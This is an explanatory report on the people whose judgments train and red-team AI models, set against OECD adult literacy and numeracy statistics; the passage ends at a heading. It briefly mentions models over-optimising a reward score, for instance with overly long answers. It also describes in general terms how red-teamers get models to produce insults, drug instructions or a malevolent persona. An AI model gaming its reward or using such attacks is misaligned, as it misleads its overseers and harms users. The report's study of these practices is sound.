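# Whose judgments train and oversee AI, compared with the literacy and numeracy of the adult population

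## How human judgments enter AI training and oversight

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude starts as a language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict which words come next. A model with only this training makes a poor assistant. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), such a model completes the phrase "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a law on internet gambling. A model with further training gives Bush's name and dates in office, then stops. Developers call this further training post-training, and it depends heavily on people who decide what a good answer looks like.

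The people whose judgments train and oversee AI form a small group, and most of them are well educated. Their judgments also affect everyone else, including the many adults who struggle with a page of dense text or a percentage. Whether it matters who makes these judgments depends on what they decide, which differs from stage to stage.

### Where people decide

The best-documented case is an old one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, keeping those who did well on a screening test. These contractors were raters, people whom a developer pays or invites to compare, score or write AI answers. They first wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned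 to imitate these on about 13,000 prompts (a prompt is whatever a user types in). They then ranked answers from best to worst, and the training set held a ranking of four to nine answers for each of about 33,000 further prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. Records showing which answer a rater preferred are called preference data.

OpenAI gave the raters written instructions to follow instead of their own taste. It asked them to work out what the person behind each prompt had wanted, and to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. OpenAI had therefore chosen these priorities before the raters judged anything. Companies seldom publish such instructions. OpenAI published the InstructGPT set but later deleted it, according to Lambert in *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the textbook.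 Lambert recovered a copy.

Above the instructions given to raters, there is now usually a developer's written statement of how its model should behave. OpenAI calls its statement the Model Spec, and Anthropic, the company behind Claude, calls its own a constitution. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can comment or propose a change, dozens have contributed text, and a group drawn from across the company approves the final wording. Outsiders contribute through feedback forms, published criticism and OpenAI's own efforts to collect public views. Many changes have come from them, but they don't approve the wording. If a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, the Model Spec requires the model to write the plan and counts an answer that opens with ethical questions as a violation. A rater who favored that answer as more responsible would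 be going against the Model Spec.

People also decide what counts as a good answer to a prompt by writing rubrics, which are lists of grading criteria. Lambert's *Lecture 7* gives a rubric for a prompt about a museum exhibition. Its hard rules require exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period, while engaging language is a softer criterion.

Red-teamers deliberately try to make a model behave badly so that the developer can find and fix the fault. Anthropic says it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing" in the September 2026 system card (the testing report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's own staff run most of the evaluations before release, and outside evaluators contribute to the decision to launch. OpenAI collected comments from nearly 200 early-access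 partners before it released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). After a product is released, users also rate answers with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below them.

### From comparisons to a score

No developer can ask a rater about every answer a model might give. It therefore trains a second model, the reward model, on the preference data, so that any new answer can get a score. The standard way of doing this goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Bradley and Terry. Write r_A and r_B for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Then

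P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so equal scores give one half, and adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it.

If 80% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the gap between their scores has to satisfy σ(gap) = 0.8, so e^gap = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 and the gap is ln 4, about 1.39. Training finds this gap by minimizing the average penalty across comparisons, where each penalty is −ln σ(score of the preferred answer − score of the other). With an 80/20 split, the average penalty is 0.69 when the gap is zero and 0.50 when it is 1.39. At a gap of 3 the average rises back to 0.65, because the penalty is large for the 20% of comparisons in which the rater chose B.

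The gap is 1.39 whether four-fifths of raters firmly want A and the rest firmly want B, or all of them are torn and lean towards A four times in five. Developers also often discard information about how strongly raters feel. Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that an early interface at Anthropic let raters answer on an eight-point scale, but training then reduced each answer to a win or loss. Raters disagree a lot, too. In the InstructGPT project, any two of them agreed 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the raters they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the left-out raters 69.6% of the time. The drop is small, but the left-out raters had come through the same hiring channels and the same screening test, so the result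 is weak evidence of how well the scores would fit the public.

The last stage needs no new human judgment. The language model answers a new prompt (InstructGPT's training used 31,000 of them), the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started, and a coefficient, β, sets the penalty's strength.

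Training can amplify a majority preference among raters well beyond its actual share. In an idealised case, a model can give only two answers, A and B, and starts out giving each half the time, while four-fifths of raters prefer A. Maximising the score minus the drift penalty makes the final odds of A over B equal to e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between the two answers' scores and β is the weight on the penalty. With β at 1, the odds are 4 to 1, which matches the raters' split. The odds rise to 16 to 1 with β at 0.5 and to about a million to one with β at 0.1, at which point users would almost never see the answer that a fifth of the raters preferred.

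The score is also at best a proxy for what people want, according to Lambert, who warns that a model can over-optimise it, finding answers that score well without being better. Excessively long answers are a familiar example.

### What AI judges and automatic checks have taken over

Models now do much of this work in place of human raters, usually by applying written principles. This is called AI feedback, and Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in 2022, was its first large documented use. A model drafts an answer, criticises it against a principle, such as whether it encourages violence, then rewrites it and repeats the process with further principles. The developer then trains on the final versions. In the next phase, a model reads two answers alongside some of the principles and picks the better one. These picks are used as preference data in the same way as human raters' choices.

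AI feedback is attractive partly because it costs less. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs between $1 and $10 or more, while one from a model costs less than a cent. Lambert also reports a rule of thumb among practitioners that human data are noisy but not very biased, while AI data are consistent but have biases that are harder to notice. For example, models used as judges tend to favour their own writing.

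AI has largely replaced people in writing the example answers used for training. On Lambert's account, answers from a stronger model are now better than what most human writers can supply at scale. For preference data, academic comparisons often find AI labels about as good as human ones, and later comparisons get the best results by sending the hard cases to people and the rest to a model. Yet the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage and keep paying for it, with a modest contract costing about $500,000. Lambert points out that the balance of human and AI preferences behind the latest models is unpublished, so people outside the companies can only guess how much influence human raters still have.

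Training in mathematics and programming often needs no judge of either kind. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program compares the model's answer with a known solution, or runs its code against tests, and rewards the model according to the result. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) observes that checking an answer does not by itself determine what to reward or by how much. People still have to decide, for example, whether a correct proof should earn less if it is needlessly long.

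Rubrics extend a similar method to subjects with no answer key. An AI judge marks each criterion and combines the marks into one score. Increasingly, a model also writes the rubric, starting from a general one for the field. In one template that Lambert reproduces, the model must write 7 to 20 items and weight each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. A person who once compared pairs of chemistry answers may now write the instructions a model follows to produce the criteria for judging thousands of them.

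Red-teaming has also become more automated. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time to search automatically for ways around its safeguards, alongside testing by human experts and external testers. IT Brief UK, a technology news site, reported that in a test of one kind of attack, OpenAI's automated red-teamer succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human participants in 13%. For Claude Opus 5, in July 2026, Anthropic ran only automated tests of chemical and biological risk and held no expert red-teaming sessions, reasoning that the model was no more capable in this area than one it had already assessed. Two months later, however, OpenAI was still testing GPT-6 Astra on difficult requests from human red-teamers and from real use.

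People are therefore left mostly with higher-level decisions about which behaviour to aim for, which criteria matter, and which results are good enough for a release. OpenAI argues that people will keep some of these decisions however capable the models become. In mathematics, intelligence can often replace detailed rules because success is objective, but it cannot settle how much weight a user's freedom should have against a risk to somebody else. This is a good argument for keeping people in charge of the rules, but it doesn't establish which people should be in charge.

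### Stating a preference, setting a rule, catching a fault

Feedback can mean stating a preference, setting a rule or catching a fault. A rater states a preference by choosing a warm reply to someone panicking about a presentation over a blunt one ("you'll be fine, practise your slides"). An OpenAI employee sets a rule by deciding whether a model should lecture someone who wants to start a tobacco company. Red-teamers who get a model to give dangerous instructions and users who notice that an answer cites a nonexistent court ruling are both catching faults.

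It is worth keeping them apart because they go wrong in different ways. A rater can hardly be mistaken about which reply she likes, though she may like the other one tomorrow. The trouble with preferences lies in whose get counted. A rule binds people who would have chosen differently, so it matters who had a say in it and whether they saw what they were trading away. With a fault there is usually something to be right or wrong about. One person who spots the invented ruling is worth more than a hundred who do not, and here knowledge and careful reading count for more than resemblance to the public. (Not always: it may take a speaker of a particular dialect to recognise an insult in it.)

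A single rater often does more than one of these jobs in the same sitting. The InstructGPT raters ranked answers, scored their overall quality from 1 to 7, and ticked boxes for made-up facts and harmful advice. If a rater misses a made-up fact and ranks that answer first, the ranking is recorded as a preference, and the reward model cannot distinguish the mistake from a matter of taste.

### When taking part amounts to oversight

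Oversight is meaningful when a person understands what they are judging and their judgment can change the system. Many people can have some contact with AI training and oversight without meeting both conditions. A well-informed critic whom no developer listens to understands the issues but can't change the system. A paid rater who clicks through technical answers without understanding them still affects the system, because the ratings go into the reward model.

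The thumbs-down button is the one part of AI training and oversight open to every user, and it can affect how models are trained. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists chats that users report through thumbs and feedback buttons among the data that may go into training. According to *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024), OpenAI used answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as false, together with other comparisons, to make GPT-4 invent facts less often than its predecessor.

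A user who clicks to mark an answer as unsatisfactory very likely doesn't know what else the click will be taken to mean. The click gives only one bit of information, which might mean that the answer was false, that it was too long, or that the model refused a request it was right to refuse. A developer may treat the click as evidence about a rule when the user only meant to complain about a paragraph.

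Users usually don't find out what happens to their feedback. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, a young and technically minded sample that does not represent users in general. The survey found that 76% had used the thumbs buttons and 29% had written a comment. Among the 152 who had written one, 11.2% reported any follow-up from OpenAI, and close to half had no view on whether anyone had dealt with their point. Most respondents felt confident that they could evaluate such systems, but this does not show that they knew what their evaluations were for.

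A bare thumbs-down therefore expresses a preference but is not meaningful oversight. At least by the two conditions, a user who spots the invented ruling, reports it in the comment box and has the report used in training has overseen the system in a small way, even if the developer never replies. But that user cannot check whether the developer interpreted the report correctly, and the 2023 interface did not let users change feedback after sending it.

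## Who rates and red-teams AI systems

A person paid by a developer to rank AI answers all week shapes a model far more than a user who occasionally clicks a thumbs-down button. Public knowledge about these raters comes from a handful of studies, several of which rely on small voluntary surveys. Only some recorded the raters' schooling, and none tested how well the raters read or handle numbers, so a degree has to serve as a rough stand-in for both skills.

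### OpenAI's early raters

Few developers since appear to have described their raters as fully as OpenAI did for InstructGPT in 2022. Ouyang and colleagues sent the raters a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 of about 40 replied. Two (10.5%) had only a high school degree, ten (52.6%) had an undergraduate degree and seven (36.8%) had a master's. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and the rest were from seven other countries, including Albania, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. About three-quarters were under 35.

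That makes 17 graduates out of 19, or 89%, but half the team, about 21 people, didn't reply. The share across the whole team could be anywhere from about 43%, if none of them had a degree, to 95%, if all of them did. The true share is probably towards the top of that range, because everyone on the team had passed the same screening test, which favoured people who write well.

Candidates had to write replies to a small set of sensitive prompts. The researchers marked each reply from 1 to 7 and looked for an average of about 6. Candidates also had to rank answers and flag sensitive text much as the researchers did. Over 96% of the project's data was in English, so the test almost certainly was too. Someone with sound judgment but weak written English would have had little chance of being selected.

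OpenAI tried to recruit contractors from a range of backgrounds. It could not legally choose them by demographic group, so it asked candidates for which topics and cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech, and took their answers into account. It does not seem to have asked a similar question about schooling. The people who wrote the prompts were also a narrow group. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that had started with its own employees.

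OpenAI's previous team of raters had a similar background. In 2020 the company trained a model to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, and 21 of the people who had compared the summaries answered a survey. Eighteen had a degree, including one with a doctorate, and three had finished their education at high school. The respondents differed from the later team mainly in nationality: 45% were American and 30% Filipino. With groups this small, a few hires could account for that change. The high level of schooling is less likely to be due to chance, since it appears in both groups.

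Of the 19 InstructGPT raters who answered a voluntary survey from OpenAI, which had hired them, 17 agreed that they had been paid fairly, and all 19 were glad they had done the work. They may well have been happier than the raters who ignored the survey.

### Anthropic's crowd of attackers

Trying to make a chatbot misbehave seems to require less education than ranking its answers. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic hired 324 people in the United States to do this. It recruited 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do short online tasks for small payments, and 17 through Upwork. Anthropic asked them to hold open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and get it to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". After each message, the red-teamer saw two possible answers and picked the more harmful one.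 Anthropic used some of these choices to train a reward model, so the red-teamers were also raters.

The Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations. Anthropic estimated that they could finish at least two sets an hour, which would pay at least $15, California's minimum wage at the time. Upwork workers earned $20 an hour.

A demographic survey of these red-teamers drew 115 responses, a response rate of 35%. In the paper's text, 66% of respondents had at least a college degree, compared with 32.9% in the US census. In its table, the share is 64.3% (62 people with a college degree and 12 with a graduate or professional one). The text and table also differ on the share of white respondents (79% and 81.7%), so the text may be based on a slightly different set of responses. By either figure, graduates were about twice as common among the respondents as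 in the population.

People with degrees were less common than among OpenAI's respondents, which fits the idea that red-teaming on a crowdwork site is easier to get into. But 209 people did not answer the survey. If none of them had a degree, the share of the whole group with one would be 23%, well below the census figure. That extreme is very unlikely, but the true share is uncertain because two-thirds of the group didn't answer. The survey also combined "high school or some college" into one category and had none for people who left school earlier, so it can't show whether the red team included any.

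Judging some of the attacks took specialist knowledge, and Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic did not know which of their workers had it. If a red-teamer got the assistant to explain how to make methamphetamine, for example, someone had to decide whether the explanation was dangerous or nonsense. They also found no attacks involving computer code, although the models had been trained on some code. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found that the assistant played a malevolent character when asked, a kind of attack missing from the crowd's data.

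### Recruiting for experience

Google DeepMind chose its recruits more carefully. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) reports on 313 US residents who attacked a chatbot, judged the resulting conversations, or did both. Of these, 225 worked as red-teamers. Medical professionals judged the conversations about health, and professional fact-checkers judged those about matters of public interest. When an attack targeted a particular group, such as Black women, members of that group judged the result, because the researchers counted lived experience as expertise.

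Participants were paid for their time at or above the local living wage, so they had no financial reason to rush. About 24% were Black or African American, 56% were women, 1% were Buddhist, and fewer than half reported having no disability. The study gives figures for ethnicity, gender, disability, age and religion, with about 10% of answers missing in each case. It gives none for education, so it does not show how many participants had finished high school.

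Education is missing here, although the study was meant to widen the range of people who test AI. Even if schooling seemed irrelevant to judging a racial slur, it is surely relevant to the rest of the job. Participants read conversations averaging 16 turns, applied a written rule to them and explained their verdicts in a suggested three to five sentences.

Some red-teaming is open to volunteers. In August 2023, a three-day public contest at the hacker convention DEF CON let people attack eight models from leading developers. Weidinger and colleagues compared samples from this contest, from Anthropic's 2022 red team and from their own project with conversations that real users had flagged as bad. They used software to sort all the conversations into 20 clusters by topic. Contestants made many attempts to extract passwords and personal data, while Anthropic's red team often asked for help with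 malicious acts or for explicit stories. About 30% of the flagged conversations fell into a cluster about advice and recommendations, which held fewer than 1% of the red-teamers' conversations.

Red-teamers' instructions and incentives explain part of this gap. DeepMind had told its red-teamers to concentrate on hate speech and stereotypes, and a contest rewards people for finding spectacular failures. The models also differed. Still, users often complained about bad advice, which the red-teamers in all three projects had hardly looked for.

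### The people who build the attack collections

Much red-teaming now consists of running a ready-made collection of attacks against a new model. The people who compile the collection decide which harms it covers. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 such people about how they work in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*. They had identified 107 suitable people by searching two popular sites for sharing AI datasets and papers. They invited 76, starting with those whose work was most downloaded and cited, and 22 accepted.

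All 22 people had a background in computer science, and fifteen were PhD students. The rest included a postdoctoral researcher, several engineers and scientists, an entrepreneur, an undergraduate, and a high school student in China who had built a collection of attacks. They lived in eight countries. Twelve had made their own collections of attacks, and ten had reused other people's.

This group is less formal than one a company might hire, and in some ways more open, since a teenager with the right skills could join. The computing background is partly a result of where the researchers looked. A nurse who tests chatbots for bad medical advice is unlikely to publish a dataset on a site for programmers. The interviews are also weak evidence about companies, because only 3 of the 16 people invited from industry agreed to take part.

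Training seems to have influenced what people in the group tested. Twenty of the 22 treated red-teaming as a search problem, in which the aim is to find as many successful attacks as possible among a vast number of prompts. Nineteen worked with single prompts and only three with longer conversations, though ordinary users often talk to a chatbot for many turns. One researcher with a machine-learning background disliked work on rewriting prompts because he felt it contributed little to technology. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that habits like these lead the field to overlook who is using a system and in what setting. They may be right, but the sample included nobody from outside computing, so the study can't show that other people would have tested differently.

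### Broader datasets and their entry conditions

Researchers have also tried to collect preferences from a much wider range of people. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and living in 38. The participants filled in a survey, and 1,396 of them then talked with AI models and scored the answers. They did this in late 2023 through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and earned £9 an hour for a task that took about 70 minutes.

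Participants had to be fluent in English, and the instructions were in English, as was 99% of the resulting text. The survey required them to write a few sentences about their values and a few more about how an AI should behave. Later they wrote their own prompts and commented on each conversation, averaging 29 words per comment. Only 10% said they were not at all familiar with language models.

The 75 countries are unevenly represented. Among participants born in the Middle East, 94% came from Israel. Kirk and colleagues recruited British and American samples meant to match the census, but only on age, gender and ethnicity. They asked about education but did not match on it, and they report that the participants as a whole skew white, Western and educated. They attribute this to recruiting everyone through one online platform, which meant that all participants were active internet users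 who had chosen to do this kind of work for money.

Language is a smaller obstacle in Community Alignment, a Meta dataset for which 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose between four answers at a time (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, so an Italian who speaks no English could take part. Participants still had to read all four answers, complete a training phase and pass attention checks. In 44% of comparisons, they also explained their choice in writing.

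A subset of 2,215 people is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but again not by education. The researchers could have included education, since they had the polling company YouGov match samples on education and region as well for a separate opinion survey of 15,000 people in the same project. They avoid calling the subset of raters "representative" because it was matched less thoroughly. Polling companies routinely treat education as something that affects opinions, but researchers tend to leave it out when they hire raters.

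Community Alignment's raters earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and level of education. Zhang and colleagues do not separate the two effects, so it is hard to tell how much a degree raised pay. Graduates' higher pay may only reflect what they could earn elsewhere, but it is still odd to pay more for a degree when raters are asked which answer they like best.

OpenAI also required participants to be able to read English when it asked roughly 1,000 people in 19 countries how its models should behave. Such a requirement excludes people who read well only in another language and people who speak English but struggle to read it. Translation would let most of the first group take part, but it would not help the second.

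Contributing to a research dataset is also different from overseeing a product. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they could not give participants any power over the AI systems people use. A participant's scores reach such a system only if a developer decides to train on them.

### How few people do most of the work

The number of people in a project can give a false idea of how many shaped the result. The last column below shows each project's output divided by the number of people who produced it. These averages are only a rough guide to how much depended on each person, because the units differ.

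| Project | People | Output | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | about 40 raters | rankings for 33,207 training prompts | about 830 |
| Anthropic's red team (Ganguli and colleagues) | 324 red-teamers | 38,961 attacks | about 120 |
| STAR (Weidinger and colleagues) | 225 red-teamers | 8,360 conversations | about 37 |
| PRISM (Kirk and colleagues) | 1,396 participants | 8,011 conversations | about 6 |
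| Community Alignment (Zhang and colleagues) | 3,603 raters | 233,319 comparisons | about 65 |

These averages can hide large differences between individuals. In Anthropic's red team, about 50 people produced about 80% of the attacks, an average of more than 600 each, while everyone else averaged fewer than 30. The work in Community Alignment was spread far more evenly. The median rater made 67 comparisons, close to the average, so a small group of very active raters can't have dominated.

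The way Anthropic paid probably contributed to the imbalance. Mechanical Turk workers earned more by finishing more sets, and some of them asked the assistant for an insulting term for a particular group, starting with a particular letter, then changed the group or the letter and asked again. One worker could produce dozens of attacks this way with little thought, and each counted as much as a carefully planned one.

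Ganguli and colleagues compared how hard different kinds of model were to attack. They checked whether their busiest red-teamers had distorted the main findings, and the findings held up. This supports the comparison between models, but the check didn't test whether those red-teamers skewed the range of harms in the data. If 50 people mostly think of insults, the dataset will be full of insults, and a model trained on it will learn more about handling insults than about handling bad financial advice.

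Anthropic collected its survey answers anonymously and could not connect them to the attacks, so it is not known whether those 50 people were mostly graduates or mostly people without degrees who relied on the site for an income. The figure of 64 to 66% describes only the people who answered the survey, and the share of attacks that came from graduates could be much higher or much lower.

OpenAI deliberately kept its team of raters small. Ouyang and colleagues wanted raters who worked on the project full time and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. To save money, they sent most comparisons to only one rater, so the reward model was often trained on a single person's judgment of an answer, with no second rater to catch a misreading.

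Datasets also stay in use after the projects that produced them end. Anthropic released its red-team attacks for others to use, and Alvarado Garcia and colleagues list the dataset as one of four widely used in the field. A researcher who downloads it in 2026 is relying mostly on attacks that about 50 Americans wrote in 2022.

### From general raters to specialists

Early projects mostly hired generalists, and the gaps in their knowledge soon became a problem. In 2022 Ganguli and colleagues suggested that organisations with the right expertise should test AI systems on subjects such as weapons and chemistry. In 2024 DeepMind was using medical professionals and fact-checkers to judge some of its red-teaming. The demand for specialists spread from safety testing to ordinary training in 2025 and 2026. Developers and their suppliers now look for lawyers, doctors and people with doctorates to write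 rubrics in their own fields.

Rubrics reduce the cost of applying expert judgment to many answers. If a doctor paid $90 an hour, the top rate in Community Alignment, spends an hour writing a rubric for answers about chest pain, and an AI judge applies it to 10,000 answers, the doctor's time costs less than a cent per answer. Paying the same doctor to read all 10,000 would cost far more. A developer that wants expert judgment therefore has good reason to pay experts for a few hours of rubric writing and have a model grade the answers.

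A rater with the right credentials can earn several times as much as a general crowdworker. Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk workers a minimum-wage rate in 2022, and PRISM's participants earned £9 an hour (about $11) in 2023, while the lowest rate in Community Alignment was $28. These projects differ in country, purpose and length, so the figures don't measure how pay has changed across the market.

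The move to specialists also changes how people with little schooling are excluded. OpenAI's published criteria for InstructGPT's raters did not require a degree, but nearly everyone who answered the survey had one, probably because of where OpenAI advertised and what it tested. A job that requires a medical licence or a doctorate excludes most adults openly, often for a good reason, since a doctor is more likely to notice a dangerous dose. But the doctor may also decide in a rubric how much detail an answer should give or how bluntly it should break bad news. A medical degree helps less with these decisions, and patients might make them differently.

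General raters have not disappeared, but how the work now divides between them and the specialists is something only the companies know.

### What developers do not disclose

No leading developer appears to have published a profile of the raters and red-teamers for a current model that is even as detailed as the InstructGPT survey. Such a profile would give their number, countries, languages, schooling and pay, and how the work was divided among them. Weidinger and colleagues found that very few reports on red-teaming describe the people who did the judging.

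Companies that supply raters advertise their experts' credentials, but the figures are the companies' own and usually describe who has signed up. That can be a poor guide to who does the work, as it was for Anthropic's red team.

Developers have some reasons not to publish information about their raters and red-teamers. Ganguli and colleagues point out that red-teaming data can be offensive and can reveal embarrassing details about a company's systems, which discourages publication. A company may also want to keep rivals from learning where it finds good raters. Neither reason applies strongly to a table of education levels. The table would contain no attacks, and a rival would gain little from learning, for example, that 70% of a company's raters have a degree.

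Privacy is a more serious concern, especially in small teams, where a rare nationality or an unusual qualification could identify someone. PRISM partly addresses this by replacing each participant's name with a code that links every score to that person's survey answers, including education. Kirk and colleagues warn that someone might still identify a participant from such detailed records. A company could instead keep its coded records internal and publish only totals, such as the share of its comparisons made by people who never went to college.

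## How adults' reading and number skills compare with the raters'

Governments test the reading and number skills of large samples of adults and publish the results by level of schooling. These results give a rough estimate of how raters and red-teamers would have scored, based on what is known about their schooling.

### How the OECD tests adults

The main international test of these skills is the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs about once a decade. In 2022–23, people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies took it on a tablet. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* defines literacy as understanding, evaluating and reflecting on written text, so a person can pronounce every word on a page and still do badly. Numeracy means using and reasoning with mathematical information in adult life.

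The OECD places people and tasks on the same scale, from 0 to 500 points, so that a person's score matches the difficulty of the tasks they can handle. It divides the scale into levels, which *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* describes in detail. The tasks in the table illustrate those descriptions, but only the ones in the first row are questions from the test. The percentages are averages across the OECD members that took part.

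| Level (score) | A reading task at this level | Adults (literacy) | A number task at this level | Adults (numeracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 (under 176) | Tell whether a sentence makes sense | 8.9% | Pick the biggest number in a set | 8.6% |
| 1 (176–225) | Find the closing time on a swimming pool's one-page notice | 17.1% | Work out the change from $20 after buying three $4 sandwiches | 16.3% |
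| 2 (226–275) | Search a college's short website for an evening class that suits beginners and costs under $50 | 31.4% | Compare two phone plans, each with a monthly fee and a charge per gigabyte | 30.6% |
| 3 (276–325) | Read two articles that disagree about a medicine and decide which makes the more credible case | 30.9% | Use a graph of prices and a table of wages to check a claim that pay has kept up | 30.6% |
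| 4 and 5 (326 and over) | Judge whether the evidence in a long, dense report supports its argument | 11.7% | Judge whether a set of data supports or refutes a claim | 13.9% |

At Level 1, the text is usually a single page of up to a few hundred words with little distracting information, and the answer closely matches the wording of the question. At Level 2, readers can handle longer texts and make simple inferences. The OECD expects only readers at Level 3 or above to judge the relevance or credibility of several pieces of information, including information from sources that contradict each other.

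The OECD counts people as having low skills if they score at or below Level 1 in literacy or numeracy. Most of them are not illiterate. ATLAS (2025), an adult education resource, gives the example of someone who can tell from a job listing whether the work is during the day or at night. According to the OECD's *Navigating Life with Low Literacy and Numeracy*, most adults with low skills understand basic sentences, but it takes them effort because their reading has never become automatic.

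### How many adults have low skills

By this definition, 31% of adults in the participating OECD countries had low skills in 2023. The share was 13% in Japan, 24% in England, 37% in the United States and 61% in Chile. Poland's figure was 48%, but it may be unreliable because many people there answered in unusual patterns.

26% of adults had low literacy and 25% had low numeracy. Since 31% were low in at least one, about 20% must have been low in both (26 + 25 − 31). This fits the OECD's statement that two in three adults with low skills do badly in both. In Japan, 10% had low literacy and 10% had low numeracy, and in Chile, the figures were 53% and 56%.

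The United States had an average literacy score of 258, almost the same as the OECD average of 260, but its scores were unusually spread out. The gap between adults at the 90th and 10th percentiles was more than 160 points, compared with an OECD average of 140. An American company can therefore find plenty of excellent readers to rate AI answers, even though more than one in four American adults reads at or below Level 1. Americans did worse in numeracy, averaging 249 points compared with 263 across the OECD.

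Two in three adults with low skills have a job. *Adults with Low Proficiency in Literacy or Numeracy* (2016), an OECD working paper on the survey's previous round, describes adults with low literacy in every social group. The OECD's *Who are the adults with low foundational skills?* sorts low-skilled adults into three rough profiles. Older people born in the country, mostly to parents with little schooling, make up 43%. Migrants who face a language barrier account for about 20%. The OECD calls the rest "unexpected underperformers" because nothing obvious in their background explains their scores. They are the youngest of the three groups, 95% of them took the test in their native language, and 22% have a degree.

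### What has changed in a decade

In the 27 countries that took part in both rounds of the survey, the share of adults with low skills rose significantly in 11, including the United States, Korea and Poland. It fell significantly only in Denmark and Finland, and did not clearly change in the other 14.

These raw figures can mislead, because a country's share of low-skilled adults can grow without anyone's skills getting worse. Suppose 20% of adults under 55 and 40% of those 55 and over have low skills. If the older group grows from 20% to 30% of adults, the overall low-skilled share rises from 24% to 26%, even though the share within each age group stays the same. Migration can have the same effect when newcomers take the test in a language they are still learning.

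The OECD tried to remove these effects by reweighting the 2023 results to give each country the same mix of ages, genders and migration backgrounds as in the earlier round. After this adjustment, the share with low skills had fallen in Canada, Chile, Denmark, England, Finland, Norway and Sweden. In Austria, a rise of about ten percentage points shrank to about six. The adjustment made little difference in Czechia, Hungary and the Slovak Republic, so their populations do seem to have become less skilled.

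The OECD also changed whom it counted. In the earlier round, it left out people who could not answer the questionnaire because of a language barrier. In 2023 it gave them a short "doorstep interview" in 43 languages and, instead of testing them, estimated their scores from facts such as age and education. These people add 1.6 percentage points to the average low-skill rate of 31%, and another 1.6 points come from people who answered the questionnaire but did not attempt the test. In Denmark, people given the doorstep interview add 5.2 points. The OECD excluded people interviewed this way from its comparison over time, so they cannot explain the rise in 11 countries.

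American adults' average literacy score fell by 12 points between 2017 and 2023, and their average numeracy score fell by 7, Education Week (2024) reported. Yet the share of Americans at the top numeracy level has grown over the past decade, according to IES, the research arm of the US education department. AI companies therefore have more highly numerate Americans to hire, while the average American has fallen further behind that group.

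### People who cannot read a sentence

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, uses a much lower standard for literacy. A person meets it if they can read and write a simple sentence about everyday life. By its count, 739 million people aged 15 and over could not do this in 2024, roughly one in eight of that age group worldwide.

The true number is probably higher, because much of the information comes from censuses and household surveys that ask people whether they can read and write. Some are embarrassed to admit they can't. Often one member of a household answers for everyone, and may not know how well a parent or an in-law reads. Officials also sometimes assume that anyone with enough years of schooling is literate. A direct test would catch at least some of these errors.

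UNESCO's 739 million and the OECD's low-skilled adults can't be added to get a world total, because the two counts overlap and cover different countries and ages. Somebody in Chile who can't read a sentence belongs in both. Many other people belong only in the OECD's count, because even adults below Level 1 in its survey can usually tell whether a simple sentence makes sense. Official statistics class nearly all Chilean adults as literate by UNESCO's definition, but over half score at or below Level 1 in the OECD's survey.

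Direct tests of adults are scarcer in poorer countries. *Skills Matter* records that the OECD tested people in Turkey and in Jakarta, Indonesia's capital, in 2014–15. Jakarta does not represent the rest of Indonesia well, since capitals tend to attract people with more schooling. Of the countries in the 2023 survey, Chile is probably the best indication of what a direct test would find in a poorer country. Its low-skilled workers earn about $10 an hour, the lowest figure in the survey. But Chile is much richer than Bangladesh or the Philippines, where OpenAI found many of its early raters.

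### How well schooling predicts skill

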